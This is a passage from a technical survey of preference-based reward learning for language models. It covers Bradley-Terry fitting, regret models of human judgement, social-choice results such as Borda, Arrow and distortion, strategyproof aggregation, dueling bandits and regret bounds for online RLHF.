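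As in inverse reinforcement learning, scores that fit the data perfectly may not represent what people want on reflection. *Attention-Limited Reward Learning* considers raters who partly follow a default, such as a liking for familiar formats or concise answers. Suppose raters would score a response 0.5 higher than the alternative after careful thought, but their habit lowers its relative score by 1. They then prefer it only 38% of the time, and the learner gives it the lower score. If the habit is consistent, Bradley-Terry scores still fit every comparison exactly. The data may also combine raters who disagree with one another, and the model treats their disagreement as noise.

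### How many comparisons, and of what

When the model is true, Pukdee and colleagues find that two properties of the data govern how well a learner ranks new pairs. The margin is the gap between the true scores of two responses, and a large gap survives a moderate error in estimation. Connectivity measures how well the training comparisons constrain the responses that matter later. It is low if two candidate rewards can nearly agree on all the training pairs and still differ widely on the test responses. In an extreme case, if people compare poems only with poems and recipes only with recipes, no amount of data shows whether a poem should score higher than a recipe. For every k above 0, their bound has the form

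accuracy ≥ (share of test pairs with a margin of at least k) − D c / (k² λ),

where λ is the connectivity, c shrinks as the data grow, and D is a constant.

They tested the idea on four public datasets. For each one, they trained a reward model on 10,000 comparisons, using a fixed Llama 3.1 model with 8 billion parameters to represent the text, and measured accuracy on test pairs from UltraFeedback:

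| Training data | Margin | Connectivity (× 10⁻⁴) | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 10.8 | 3.3 | 74.0% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 10.5 | 0.9 | 74.8% |
| SHP | 8.8 | 15.1 | 78.4% |
| UltraFeedback | 11.3 | 9.0 | 82.2% |

The first two datasets mostly concern safety, so their comparisons provide little information about the general requests in the test. SHP does better despite its smaller margins. Four datasets are too few to establish much, and UltraFeedback has an advantage because the test data resembles its own. The correct answers in the test also came from another reward model, so "accuracy" here means agreement with that model.

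### Judging by reward or by regret

For behaviour that unfolds over time, the learner also has to assume what people are comparing. Most methods assume, as Skalse and colleagues did, that people shown two short clips of behaviour judge them by the total reward within each. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022) give a counterexample in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*. In one clip, a car speeds towards a brick wall but has not hit it yet. In the other, a car escapes a crash with only a scrape. The first clip has the higher total reward, but most people would presumably prefer the second.

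Knox and colleagues propose that people judge by regret, which here compares a clip with the best possible behaviour from the same starting point. If actions have certain results, the regret of a clip is

V(start) − [rewards in the clip + V(end)],

where V(s) is the highest total reward obtainable from state s onwards. The probability of preferring one clip is again logistic, now in the difference of the two regrets. If results are uncertain, the full formula judges the decision and not the luck, so a winning lottery ticket can still have been a bad purchase.

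To test this, they taught people on Amazon Mechanical Turk a game in which a delivery van crosses a grid. Reaching the destination earned $50, hitting a sheep cost $50, and each move had a small cost. Each person then compared 40 to 50 pairs of clips. After removing people who had misunderstood the task, Knox and colleagues had 1,812 preferences from 50 people. They measured how well each model predicted choices that it had not been fitted to:

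| Model of judgement | Average log loss | Typical probability given to the actual choice |
|---|---|---|
| Coin flip | 0.69 | 50% |
| Total reward | 0.62 | 54% |
| Regret | 0.57 | 57% |

The regret model predicted the choices better than the total-reward model, though neither predicted them well. With about 18 to 90 preferences, the regret model led to near-optimal driving more often, but with about 180 or more, both models always did. However, Knox and colleagues had collected some of the comparisons specifically to help the total-reward model, which otherwise led to worse driving than moving the van at random.

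Knox and colleagues also prove that unlimited comparisons based on regret always identify the best policies. Comparisons of total reward can fail to do so. Suppose the van receives a reward of −1 for every step until it reaches its destination. Adding 2 to every reward changes the totals of two equally long clips by the same amount, so comparisons of total reward stay the same, but the van now does best by never arriving. Regret, by contrast, changes when the best behaviour changes. However, the regret model makes the stronger assumption that people can recognise the best behaviour when they see it, which is doubtful for tasks in which the rater has less information than the machine.

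*A Regret Minimization Framework on Preference Learning in Large Language Models* (Kim, Cho and colleagues, 2026) applies regret to partly finished chains of reasoning. Its premise is that people judge an unfinished argument by where they expect it to lead. The paper's loss, RePO, contains the DPO term and a second term that measures how far the rest of the response departs from what the best model would write. The table compares RePO with DPO and with KTO, which draws on the psychology of gains and losses. In all three cases, training started from Qwen3-4B, an open model.

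| Method | Arena-Hard (chat) | MT-Bench (chat, out of 10) | GSM8K (school mathematics) | MATH (competition mathematics) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 44.5% | 6.79 | 87.9% | 56.7% |
| KTO | 63.9% | 8.22 | 90.8% | 67.4% |
| RePO | 60.1% | 8.09 | 90.6% | 65.5% |

RePO clearly beats DPO, but KTO, which does not use regret, does slightly better than RePO on all four tests. RePO beats KTO on some other tests, including GSM8K with a smaller model. These results are weak evidence about how people judge, because the mathematics labels recorded whether an answer was correct and the chat data were synthetic. Knox and colleagues' experiment tests this more directly.

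### Whether training raises the preferred answer

Bareilles, Fageot and colleagues (2025), in *On Monotonicity in AI Alignment*, trained six Llama models on UltraFeedback and found that training on "y is better than z" often failed to make the model more likely to say y. After a training step, the score of either response could rise or fall.

They prove that, for DPO and many related methods, giving a little extra weight to a comparison at a well-behaved minimum of the loss widens the gap between the winner's score and the loser's. But the loss depends only on this gap, and a model can widen it by lowering both scores. Suppose a response's score is a weighted sum of two features, which are (1, 0) for the winner y and (2, 1) for the loser z. A training step moves the weights in the direction of y's features minus z's, which is (−1, −1). The score of y then falls by one unit and the score of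 z by three. Such cases are easy to produce because responses to the same prompt share many features.

A guarantee for the preferred response itself needs much stronger conditions. It holds if every response has its own independent score, but such a model learns nothing about responses it hasn't seen. Bareilles and colleagues consider the guarantee highly unlikely to hold for language models. Even the guarantee about the gap has exceptions. IPO pulls every gap towards a fixed target, so if y already leads z by more than the target, training on another win for y reduces its lead. Bareilles and colleagues worry that such effects could give raters a reason to misreport their preferences.

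### Judging methods by win rate

A falling DPO loss is therefore a poor sign of progress. Suppose a model gives a good response 30% of the time, a middling one 20% and a bad one 50%, and people always prefer the better of any two. Suppose training on "good beats middling" then changes the shares to 20%, 10% and 70%. The DPO loss falls because the good response is now twice as common as the middling one, up from 1.5 times. But people prefer the trained model's response to the original model's only 40.5% of the time, counting ties as half.

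Zhang and Ranganath argue that the win rate is the measure that matters. They require an evaluation to weight prompts and responses by how often they occur and, when each side has only one response, to give a higher score for a higher probability of being preferred. They prove that the only evaluations meeting both conditions are win rates against some chosen opponent, where each preference probability may first be transformed by a fixed increasing function. Average reward qualifies only if the Bradley-Terry model is true.

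The same analysis shows a limit on how much a model can improve by being trained to copy the preferred responses. If the original model gives responses A and B equally often and people always prefer A, the copy will give A 75% of the time. It beats the original in 62.5% of comparisons, while a model that always gave A would win 75%.

Optimising the win rate directly has proved difficult. Zhang and Ranganath tried 72 settings on a model with 2.8 billion parameters, and in 19 of them the trained model lost to its starting point more often than it won. Even training with the judge that would later score the model, instead of a learned approximation, did not reliably help. The success of the optimisation predicted the win rate better than the choice of objective did. Zhang and Ranganath recommend keeping the DPO checkpoint with the highest win rate rather than the one with the lowest loss.

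A win rate also depends on the opponent. If Bradley-Terry holds, the same model is best against every opponent. In the cycle of A, B and C, A does best against B, B against C, and C against A, so the choice of opponent determines which model is best.

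## Combining the preferences of many people

Suppose 60% of raters prefer answer A to answer B by 1 unit of utility, and the other 40% prefer B by 10 units. If nobody makes a mistake, A wins 60% of the comparisons, even though its average utility is 0.4 × 10 − 0.6 × 1 = 3.4 lower than B's, because each comparison counts as one vote however strong the rater's preference is. If the 40% preferred B by only 1 unit, the votes would be the same, but A's average utility would be 0.2 higher than B's.

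Raters' mistakes give some information about how strong their preferences are. If each rater follows the Bradley-Terry model on this scale, the 60% who prefer A choose it 73% of the time and the other 40% almost never choose it, so A wins 44% of the comparisons. If the raters are more careful and treat every gap as three times as large, A wins 57%.

### The Borda score

The Borda score of an option is the chance that a randomly chosen rater prefers it to another option drawn at random. Ranking by this score is equivalent to a voting rule that Jean-Charles de Borda proposed in the 18th century. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) prove in *Distributional Preference Learning* that Bradley-Terry fitting ranks options by their Borda scores, assuming that each option can be scored independently and that every pair is compared equally often. The result holds regardless of which differences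 between raters the data leave out, such as who the rater was or which instructions the rater followed. The paper calls this missing information "hidden context".

Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, give a short proof that ranking options by fitted score gives the same order as ranking them by Borda score. At the best fit, an option's average predicted chance of winning equals its actual average, which is its Borda score, and the predicted chance rises with the fitted score.

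Suppose 60% of raters rank three options in the order A, B, C, and the other 40% rank them B, C, A. Option C is a slightly worse version of B.

| Option | Wins against A | Wins against B | Wins against C | Borda score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| B | 40% | – | 100% | 70% |
| C | 40% | 0% | – | 20% |

A reward model fitted to these comparisons scores B highest, although most raters prefer A to the other two. Halpern and colleagues describe the Borda score as favouring options that are broadly acceptable over those with narrower majority support.

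Siththaranjan and colleagues show that the fitted ranking matches the ranking by average utility if the differences between raters act like independent noise of the same kind on every option. Their example of a failure is an assistant for college applicants. Most of its users come from richer families and slightly prefer not to read about the Pell Grant, an American grant for poorer students, while the poorer users need the information badly. Including it gives higher average utility, but the reward model learns to rank answers without it higher. They also prove that no method can always recover the ranking by average utility from comparisons, however many are collected.

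Their remedy gives each response a distribution of scores. In one version, response a has a mean μ(a) and a spread s(a), and the chance that a rater prefers a to b is

Φ((μ(a) − μ(b)) / √(s(a)² + s(b)²)),

where Φ is the cumulative bell curve. A "categorical" version instead spreads probability over a fixed list of scores. A wide distribution is a sign that hidden context matters for that response.

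They tested both versions on HH-RLHF, where raters judged half of the pairs by helpfulness and half by harmlessness. The models were not given the criterion used for each pair. The table shows how often each model scored a harmful "jailbroken" response above a safe one, and how often it matched the raters' helpfulness judgments.

| Model | Prefers the jailbroken response | Accuracy on helpfulness |
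|---|---|---|
| Standard, helpfulness data only | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Standard, harmlessness data only | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Standard, all data | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Mean and spread, ranked by mean | 30.5% | 68.4% |
| Mean and spread, ranked by 1st percentile | 20.3% | 66.4% |
| Categorical, ranked by mean | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| Categorical, ranked by 1st percentile | 13.4% | 66.2% |

The new models did worse than the standard one when responses were ranked by mean score, so the improvement comes from ranking by a low percentile, which penalises responses that divide the raters. But a response can also divide raters because a minority values it highly, so ranking by a low percentile might hide information about the Pell Grant.

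### Arrow's theorem

If the data contained only A and B, A would win by 60% to 40%. Adding C puts B first, though nobody has changed their mind about A and B. The economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that, with three or more options and a finite number of people, no rule for turning individual rankings into a group ranking meets all of these conditions:

- **Unrestricted preferences.** The rule works for any combination of complete and transitive individual rankings.
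- **A consistent result.** The group ranking is also complete and transitive.
- **Unanimity.** If everyone prefers one option to another, so does the group.
- **Independence of irrelevant alternatives.** The group's order of two options depends only on how people rank those two.
- **No dictator.** No single person's preferences always decide the result.

A reward model with a free score for every option violates independence but satisfies the other conditions. This matters in practice because, as Halpern and colleagues point out, language models write many paraphrases of the same answer, and the number of paraphrases in the data can change the scores. They describe a remedy that gives less weight to responses with many close neighbours, which requires a definition of "close".

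Arrow's theorem applies to rules that use only rankings. If we could measure everyone's utility on a common scale, ranking options by average utility would satisfy independence, because adding C doesn't change the averages for A and B.

### Losing unanimity

Real reward models have to score responses they haven't seen, so they can't give every response its own score. Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2024), in *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback*, study rewards that are a weighted sum of a response's features, and test them against two axioms. Pareto optimality, or unanimity, requires the model to rank one response above another if everyone prefers it. Pairwise majority consistency requires the model to return the ranking that agrees with the majority on every pair, if such a ranking exists and the model can represent it. They prove that fitting such a reward with any of the usual convex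 losses, including Bradley-Terry's, can violate both axioms.

In their counterexample, responses differ in two features, labeled here as detail and warmth. Sixty percent of raters value the two equally, and 40% dislike detail and don't care about warmth. Three responses have (detail, warmth) values of (2, 1), (1, 1) and (0, 0), so the two groups rank them in opposite orders. The best fit spaces the three scores equally. The first response has one more unit of detail than the second, and the second has one more unit of both detail and warmth than the third, so equal spacing requires a weight of zero on warmth. The weight on detail is about 0.27.

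Adding a near-copy of each response hardly changes the fit. Suppose the copy of the third response has slightly less detail than the original and gains twice as much warmth as it loses in detail. Both groups prefer the copy to the original, but the reward model scores it lower because it has less detail.

Hollender and Kraiczy (2026) prove in *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* that unanimity can still fail with more flexible models, specifically polynomials of any fixed degree and small neural networks. For weighted sums, they show that unanimity holds if the differences within compared pairs are all the same size and spread evenly across all directions, though majority consistency can still fail. They suggest that developers could protect unanimity by choosing which pairs to compare. Large groups of raters seldom agree unanimously, but Hollender and Kraiczy note that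 the result also applies when the "voters" are a few written principles, such as helpfulness and honesty.

Ge and colleagues propose a different rule, which fills the ranking from the top. The eligible responses for each position are those that a weighted sum can place there without overruling a unanimous preference, and the one that wins the most majority contests takes the position. This satisfies both axioms, but it assumes that a weighted sum can represent every rater's ranking. Nasipuri, Ray Chowdhury and Roy (2026) drop that assumption in *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* by allowing a correction to each response's score. They also train the weighted sum to break the axioms as rarely as possible, because new responses have no correction. On one dataset of real preferences, the resulting sum had 16% fewer violations than one fitted with Bradley-Terry.

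### Distortion

*Distortion of AI Alignment* (Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang, 2025) measures how much average utility people lose when a method learns only from comparisons. It assumes that utilities lie between 0 and 1 and that each person prefers x to y with probability σ(β(u(x) − u(y))), where a larger β means fewer mistakes. A method's distortion is the worst-case ratio, over all populations, of the highest available average utility to the average utility the method achieves with unlimited comparisons. A perfect method has a distortion of 1.

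If each person makes one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below

D = (β/2) × (1 + e^(−β)) / (1 − e^(−β)).

Suppose β = 10 and 1% of people give one special option a utility of 1 and everything else 0. The other 99% give the special option 0 and everything else about 0.002. The special option has an average utility of 0.01, five times that of any other. But the few strong preferences for it exactly balance the many weak ones against it, so every pair of options ties at 50% and no method can tell from the comparisons which option is special.

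Standard training, without a penalty for leaving the reference model, picks the option with the highest Borda score. Gölz and colleagues prove that the distortion of this method is at most D², and at least about β when β is large. Nash learning from human feedback instead looks for a mixture of answers that no other mixture beats on average, which voting theorists call a maximal lottery. If people prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A, each two times in three, the maximal lottery gives each answer a third of the time. The distortion of Nash learning is exactly D, the best possible.

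The proof that it is at most D is short. For utilities between 0 and 1,

σ(β(u(x) − u(y))) − 1/2 ≤ β[L u(x) − ℓ u(y)],

where L = 1/4 and ℓ = (σ(β) − 1/2)/β are the slopes of two straight lines that bound the logistic curve. Draw x from the learned mixture and y from the best one, and average over people. The left side is at least 0, because no mixture beats the learned one. The learned mixture therefore has at least ℓ/L times the best average utility, and L/ℓ = D.

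| β | Chance of choosing correctly when the gap is 1 | Nash learning (D) | Standard training, at most (D²) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 1.08 | 1.17 |
| 5 | 99.3% | 2.53 | 6.42 |
| 10 | 99.995% | 5.00 | 25.0 |

The guarantees get worse as raters become more reliable and their mistakes reveal less. If there is a limit on how far training may move the model, the standard method's distortion can grow exponentially with β, while that of Nash learning stays at D. This happens when most comparisons involve an answer that the limited model can hardly ever give, because the scores of the answers it can give then depend mainly on how they do against that one rather than against each other.

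### Raters who misreport

In the example with A, B and C, the 60% can get their favourite by lying. If they report the ranking A, C, B, B's Borda score falls to 40% and A wins with 60%.

*Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) shows that, under one existing method, a single rater can make the result almost arbitrarily bad by exaggerating a preference about a feature that nobody else cares about. A method is strategyproof if no rater can gain by lying. The paper proves that any strategyproof method with k raters can end up with only 1/k of the best average utility. The proof uses the Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem, under which such a method must in general follow one fixed rater or choose between two fixed options.

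They avoid this problem by assuming that the model's features can vary independently of one another. Their algorithm fits separate weights for each rater and takes the median weight for each feature, so exaggerating has little effect. The incentive to lie shrinks as each rater makes more comparisons. If the number of raters also grows, and the comparisons per rater grow fast enough, the result approaches the best average utility.

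Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, identify other strategyproof rules, including following a rater chosen at random and holding a vote on each choice the model will face. Both ignore how strongly people hold their preferences. In the opening case, compared with always giving B, the random rater lowers average utility by 0.6 × 3.4 = 2.04 units, and a majority vote lowers it by 3.4. Developers could also pay raters to be honest, and *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes payment schemes that reward truthful opinions even when nobody can check them.

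Even if every rater is honest, whoever decides which items they judge can influence what a model learns. In *Feedback Gerrymandering*, Liu, Guo and Conitzer (2026) used raters' past judgments to choose which new items each rater would judge, aiming to raise or lower a model's scores. They did not change how many items each rater judged or how many raters judged each item. In four tests on the safety of chatbot responses, the share that the trained model flagged as unsafe rose by 5 to 63 percentage points, although one of the smaller increases could have been due to chance. In a test on road hazards in videos, they both raised and lowered scores, and the effect was smaller when some assignments were fixed by a rule that ignores past judgments.

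*RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) raises a more basic objection, that raters' answers often express no real preference. It argues that developers should check for this before deciding how to aggregate the answers.

### What the target should be

A reward model's error e depends on the intended objective we compare it with, and people disagree about what that objective should be for a group.

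The main argument for average utility is a theorem that John Harsanyi published in 1955. As *The Sign Estimator* (2025) states it, a group must maximise the sum of utilities if its preferences and each person's satisfy the von Neumann-Morgenstern axioms, it treats everyone alike, and it is indifferent whenever everyone is. Adding utilities requires a common scale, which the axioms don't provide, so someone has to decide how much each person's units count. In the opening case, dividing the utilities of the 40% by 10 leaves their preferences unchanged but makes A the better answer.

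Majority rule avoids this problem, which is the strongest argument for it. With two options, Kenneth May proved in 1952 that it is the only rule that treats all voters alike, treats both options alike, and lets one person break a tie by changing their mind. It also gives nobody a reason to exaggerate. With more options, majorities can prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A, and a maximal lottery is one way to extend majority rule to such cases. But majority rule would impose a loss of 10 on 40% of people for a gain of 1 to the rest, which seems hard to defend if those numbers are even roughly right.

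Supporters of a fair compromise hold that small gains to many people can't always justify a large loss to a few. Halpern and colleagues compare an answer worth 2 to everyone with one worth 3 to half of the people and 1 to the others. The averages are equal, but the product of utilities, known as Nash welfare, is higher for the first. Wojtowicz and colleagues instead maximise average utility subject to a limit on how much any person or group may lose. These targets need more than one comparison per rater, because single comparisons can't distinguish an indifferent population from one split between strong opposing views. According to Halpern and colleagues, two comparisons per rater can be enough under mild conditions.

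Using a separate model for each group can remove the conflict. *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (Brodkey, Tamez and Roth, 2026) describes two equally large groups with different favourite answers, where each group gets a utility of 1 from its favourite and 0 from the other. Any single mixture of the answers has an average utility of 0.5, while giving each group its favourite achieves 1. The paper's algorithm guarantees a distortion of at most about D within every named group simultaneously, even if the groups overlap. In a test on people's ratings of four coffees, the worst-off group had a distortion of 1.08, compared with 1.28 for ordinary Nash learning. Both are far below the theoretical worst cases for reliable raters.

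Halpern and colleagues warn that personal models may reinforce what their users already believe. Personal models also can't settle decisions that affect several people, such as which patient should receive a kidney.

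## Regret when the learner sees only comparisons

A search engine can compare two ranking programs by mixing their results on one page and seeing which program's links people click. It has to decide which programs to compare next, and its users get worse results while it learns. Regret is a natural measure of how well it does, but the standard algorithms need numerical losses. Hedge receives the loss of every option and EXP3 receives the loss of the option it chose, whereas a click shows only which of two programs did better.

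In the dueling bandit problem, the learner picks two of K options each round, possibly the same one twice, and sees which wins. Option i beats option j with an unknown probability P(i, j), and every option has a 50% chance against itself.

### Choosing a comparator

With numerical losses, the usual comparator is the option with the lowest total loss. Comparisons provide no totals, so somebody has to decide what "best" means. Four definitions are common:

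- **Condorcet winner:** an option that beats each of the others more than half the time.
- **Copeland winner:** an option that beats the greatest number of others more than half the time.
- **Borda winner:** the option with the highest Borda score, which is its average chance of beating the others.
- **Von Neumann winner:** a maximal lottery over the options, which wins at least half the time against each of them.

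These definitions can give different winners. In the earlier example, where 60% of raters rank three options A, B, C and the other 40% rank them B, C, A, the Borda winner is B, but A wins under the other three definitions.

Some sets of options have no Condorcet winner. *Copeland Dueling Bandits* (Zoghi, Karnin and colleagues, 2018) reports that this happens regularly with search rankings, and that a Condorcet winner becomes less likely as the number of ranking programs grows. The other three kinds of winner always exist, although several options may tie as Copeland or Borda winners. *Contextual Dueling Bandits* (Dudík, Hofmann and colleagues, 2015) uses game theory to show that a von Neumann winner exists. In the game, two players each pick an option and the loser pays the winner $1. Neither player can have an advantage because the game is the same for both, so von Neumann's minimax theorem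 guarantees a lottery over the options that at least breaks even on average against any option. If there is a Condorcet winner, it is also the only von Neumann winner.

The definitions also respond differently to duplicates, which are common when the options are decision rules or paraphrased answers. Suppose A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A, each two times in three, and somebody adds an exact copy of B:

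| Comparator | Before the copy | After the copy |
|---|---|---|
| Condorcet | None | None |
| Copeland | A, B and C tie with one win each | A, with two wins |
| Borda | A, B and C tie at 50% | A, with 56% |
| Von Neumann | A, B and C, each a third of the time | A and C, each a third of the time, with B and its copy sharing the rest |

Where a Condorcet winner does exist, an exact copy of it removes it. The two tie, so neither beats every other option.

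Each comparator leads to its own regret bound. Zoghi and colleagues measure regret by how many fewer opponents the chosen options beat than a Copeland winner does. They assume that the probabilities never change and that no two options are exactly even. With K options, the regret of their first algorithm over T rounds grows in proportion to K² + K ln T. Because ln T grows very slowly, the K² term can matter more. Microsoft's search engine Bing ran about 200 experiments at a time, and with that many options, a test would need more rounds than the age of the universe in nanoseconds before K ln T was as large as K². A second algorithm removes the K² term, and its regret grows in proportion to K ln K ln T.

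### The cost of a Borda comparator

Saha, Koren and Mansour (2020), in *Adversarial Dueling Bandits*, allow the probabilities to change arbitrarily from round to round, though not in response to the learner's choices (policy regret is a measure that allows for such responses). Their comparator is the option with the highest total Borda score in hindsight. The regret in each round is that option's score minus the average score of the two options the learner picked. Their algorithm, Dueling-EXP3, works as follows:

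1. Draw two options x and y independently, using the same probabilities q for both.
2. If x wins, add 1/(K q(x) q(y)) to the estimated total score of x. Otherwise add nothing.
3. Set the new probabilities by exponential weights on the estimated totals, as in Hedge, but pick an option uniformly at random in a small share of the draws.

These estimates are right on average. The learner draws i as x with probability q(i), pairs it with j with probability q(j), and sees i win with probability P(i, j). Dividing by q(i) and q(j) cancels the two drawing probabilities and leaves the average of P(i, j) over all j. But dividing by two small probabilities makes the estimates much more variable than those of EXP3, which divides by only one. The algorithm has to explore more to control this variability. With 10 options and a million rounds, it makes about 3% of its draws uniformly at random.

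The expected regret is at most 6(K ln K)^(1/3) T^(2/3). With K = 10 options and T = 1,000,000 rounds, that is about 171,000, while the bound for EXP3 with numerical losses is about 6,800. The EXP3 bound grows with √T, which is 1,000 here, while T^(2/3) is 10,000. A better proof might reduce the constant 6, but Saha and colleagues prove that every algorithm has regret of order K^(1/3) T^(2/3) on some problem, so no algorithm can improve the rate of growth by more than a logarithmic factor.

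To see why comparisons cost so much here, suppose half of the options are strong and half are weak. A strong option beats a weak one 90% of the time, and options of equal strength are even. The Borda scores are then about 0.7 for strong options and 0.3 for weak ones. Now let one strong option beat the weak ones slightly more often, with probability 0.9 + ε, while it stays even with the other strong options. This makes it the Borda winner, but the learner can find it only by matching strong options against weak ones. Each such duel has a regret of about

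0.7 − (0.7 + 0.3)/2 = 0.2.

Detecting a difference of ε takes about 1/ε² duels for each strong option, so the search has regret of order K/ε². If the learner instead settles for another strong option, its regret is of order ε per round, or εT in total. The worst ε for the learner is the one that makes these two regrets equal, ε = (K/T)^(1/3), and both are then of order K^(1/3) T^(2/3).

In an ordinary bandit problem, the learner can test a nearly optimal option by using it, which adds only about ε to the regret each time. The search then adds K/ε instead of K/ε², and setting K/ε equal to εT gives a regret of √(KT). The probabilities in the hard case never change, so the higher rate does not come from an adversary who keeps changing people's preferences.

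It does depend on the comparator. Dudík and colleagues use a method called sparring, in which two copies of a bandit algorithm play against each other. One copy picks aₜ and the other picks bₜ, and the winner receives 1 and the loser −1. Write v(i, j) for the expected payment to i in a duel with j. Compared with always picking some option c, the two copies have regrets of

Σ [v(c, bₜ) − v(aₜ, bₜ)] and Σ [v(c, aₜ) − v(bₜ, aₜ)].

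Since v(bₜ, aₜ) = −v(aₜ, bₜ), these terms cancel when we add the two copies' regrets. The sum is Σ [v(c, aₜ) + v(c, bₜ)], the total c would have won against the learner's own choices. Each copy receives a number in every round, so its regret grows only as √T, and so does the sum.

This regret does not measure how c performs against options the learner never picks. In the hard case, a learner that picked only strong options would have no such regret, even if it never found the Borda winner. Whether that is acceptable depends on why anyone would care about results against weak options. If the weak options are bad answers that nobody will use, the √T guarantee seems more relevant.

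### Turning comparisons back into rewards

The hard case requires an option that beats weak opponents more often than the other strong options do, but wins only half its duels against those strong options. This can't happen under the Bradley-Terry model. If the option beat weak opponents 95% of the time and the other strong options did so 90% of the time, it would have to beat those strong options 68% of the time. The learner could then find it through duels between strong options, which add little regret.

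Wang, Liu and Jin (2023), in *Is RLHF More Difficult than Standard RL?*, show how far this kind of structure can help. They assume that a true reward exists, that it belongs to a known class of candidates, and that the chance of preferring one attempt at a task to another is a known function σ of the difference in their rewards. Their "preference-to-reward interface" sits between the people and an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm:

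1. Make one attempt at the task by acting at random, and keep it as a reference.
2. When the algorithm needs the reward of a new attempt, compute how much better it is than the reference under every remaining candidate.
3. If the candidates nearly agree, return the answer from any one of them without asking anybody.
4. Otherwise, ask people to compare the attempt with the reference many times, and convert the share of wins into a difference in reward. Under the Bradley-Terry model, for example, 73% becomes a difference of 1.
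5. Discard the candidates that fit the answers badly, and reuse any answer already given if the same attempt comes up again.

The algorithm learns only differences from the reference, which are enough to find the best policy. Wang and colleagues prove that it needs no more attempts than it would with the true rewards, as long as it can tolerate small errors in the rewards. The number of comparisons depends on the complexity of the class of candidates, not on the number of attempts.

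"Little extra cost" therefore refers mainly to the number of attempts, and people may still have to make a great many comparisons. In a small task with n combinations of state and action, the bound on attempts grows in proportion to n, and the bound on comparisons grows in proportion to n². Building comparisons directly into a particular learning algorithm can reduce how many are needed.

The range of the rewards matters even more. The number of comparisons grows in proportion to 1/α², where α is the smallest slope of σ over the possible differences in reward. For the logistic curve, the slope is smallest at the largest difference:

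| Largest difference in reward | Chance that the worse option wins | 1/α² |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 27% | 26 |
| 5 | 0.67% | 23,000 |
| 10 | 0.0045% | 490 million |

When one option almost always wins, its share of wins hardly changes if its lead grows from 9 to 10, so the number of comparisons needed to measure the lead grows exponentially with its size. Wang and colleagues conjecture that a finer analysis could avoid this growth, since a learner seldom needs to know exactly how bad a very bad option is.

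### When the rewards cannot be recovered

Wang and colleagues also prove that their assumptions about σ are needed. Suppose people prefer a good outcome to a middling one 70% of the time, the middling one to a bad one 80% of the time, and the good one to the bad one 90.3% of the time. The logistic curve fits these figures with rewards of 0.847, 0 and −1.386. Another increasing curve fits them equally well with rewards of 0.2, 0 and −0.3.

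Now let the learner choose between the middling outcome for certain and a gamble with a 61% chance of the good outcome and a 39% chance of the bad one. The gamble is worth −0.024 on the first scale and 0.005 on the second, so the right choice depends on which curve is true. No number of comparisons between outcomes can settle this. (The paper prints the two probabilities the other way round, but the certain outcome is then better on both scales.)

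The second impossibility result covers people who never make mistakes. Their comparisons reveal only the order of the outcomes, which is not enough to choose between gambles, as in the example of the holidays in Cardiff, Bangkok and Amsterdam. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's method would resolve both cases by asking people to compare the gambles themselves. But in this setting people see only attempts that happened, not the chances behind them.

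When no reward fits the comparisons, Wang and colleagues aim for a von Neumann winner. If people judge only how an attempt ends, the learner can find one by running two copies of a suitable reinforcement learning algorithm against each other, as in sparring.

### Online training of language models

Developers increasingly collect comparisons during training instead of beforehand, and update the model after each round. *Data-dependent Exploration for Online Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Zhang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) proves a regret bound for this process that grows as √T, apart from logarithmic factors. Regret is measured as the probability that the best model's response would beat an opponent's, minus the probability that the learner's response would.

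Their method adds a bonus to the DPO loss for responses unlike those people have already compared. The proof assumes that the Bradley-Terry model holds, that the true reward is a weighted sum of d known features, and that it belongs to a finite class of candidates. One term of the bound is of order d√T multiplied by a factor that grows exponentially with the largest possible difference in reward. So the bound still depends on the range of rewards, even though regret is measured in win probabilities.

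Zhang and colleagues present a second bound as an improvement for cases where the comparisons cover the feature space well. It replaces d√T with √(dT/γ), where γ measures how well the comparisons cover the least-covered direction. But they also limit the length of each feature vector to 1, so γ can't exceed 1/d. This means √(dT/γ) is never smaller than d√T, and any gain must come from logarithmic factors.

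In experiments on an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, the method had a win rate of 74.1% after three rounds of training, on prompts like those used in training. The best earlier method had 73.2% and plain DPO had 72.5%. Each figure has a margin of error of about half a point. The same preference model supplied the training comparisons and judged the results. The experiments also used a simpler bonus than the theorem requires, so they are only indirect evidence for the theory.

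### Logarithmic regret and a regularised comparator

A much smaller bound is possible for the KL-regularised objective, which is the expected reward minus β times the KL divergence from the reference model. Wu, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *f-Divergence Regularized RLHF*, prove that regret on this objective can grow as slowly as ln T and extend the result to a family of other penalties. They too assume that the Bradley-Terry model holds and that a finite class of candidates contains the true reward, which here lies between 0 and 1.

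The improvement comes from how errors in the estimated reward affect the model. After t rounds, the error is typically of order 1/√t. A learner that always gives the response with the highest estimated reward can lose an amount proportional to this error, and 1/√t adds up to about 2,000 over a million rounds. With the KL penalty, the best model changes gradually as the reward changes, and small changes to the model near the optimum hardly affect the objective. Wu and colleagues show that the loss in each round is then at most the average squared error divided by β. The squared error is of order 1/t, which adds up to about 14 over a million rounds.

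But the comparator here is the best model under the penalty, not the model with the highest reward. Suppose the reference model gives two responses equally often, their rewards are 1 and 0, and β = 1. The best regularised model gives the better response only 73% of the time. A learner that matched it would have no regret on the regularised objective, but over a million rounds it would get about 269,000 less total reward than a model that always gave the better response.

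The two kinds of regret are related. A model that always gave the best response y* would pay a penalty of β ln(1/π_ref(y*)), where π_ref(y*) is the reference model's probability of giving y*. The best regularised model does at least as well on the regularised objective, so for a single prompt

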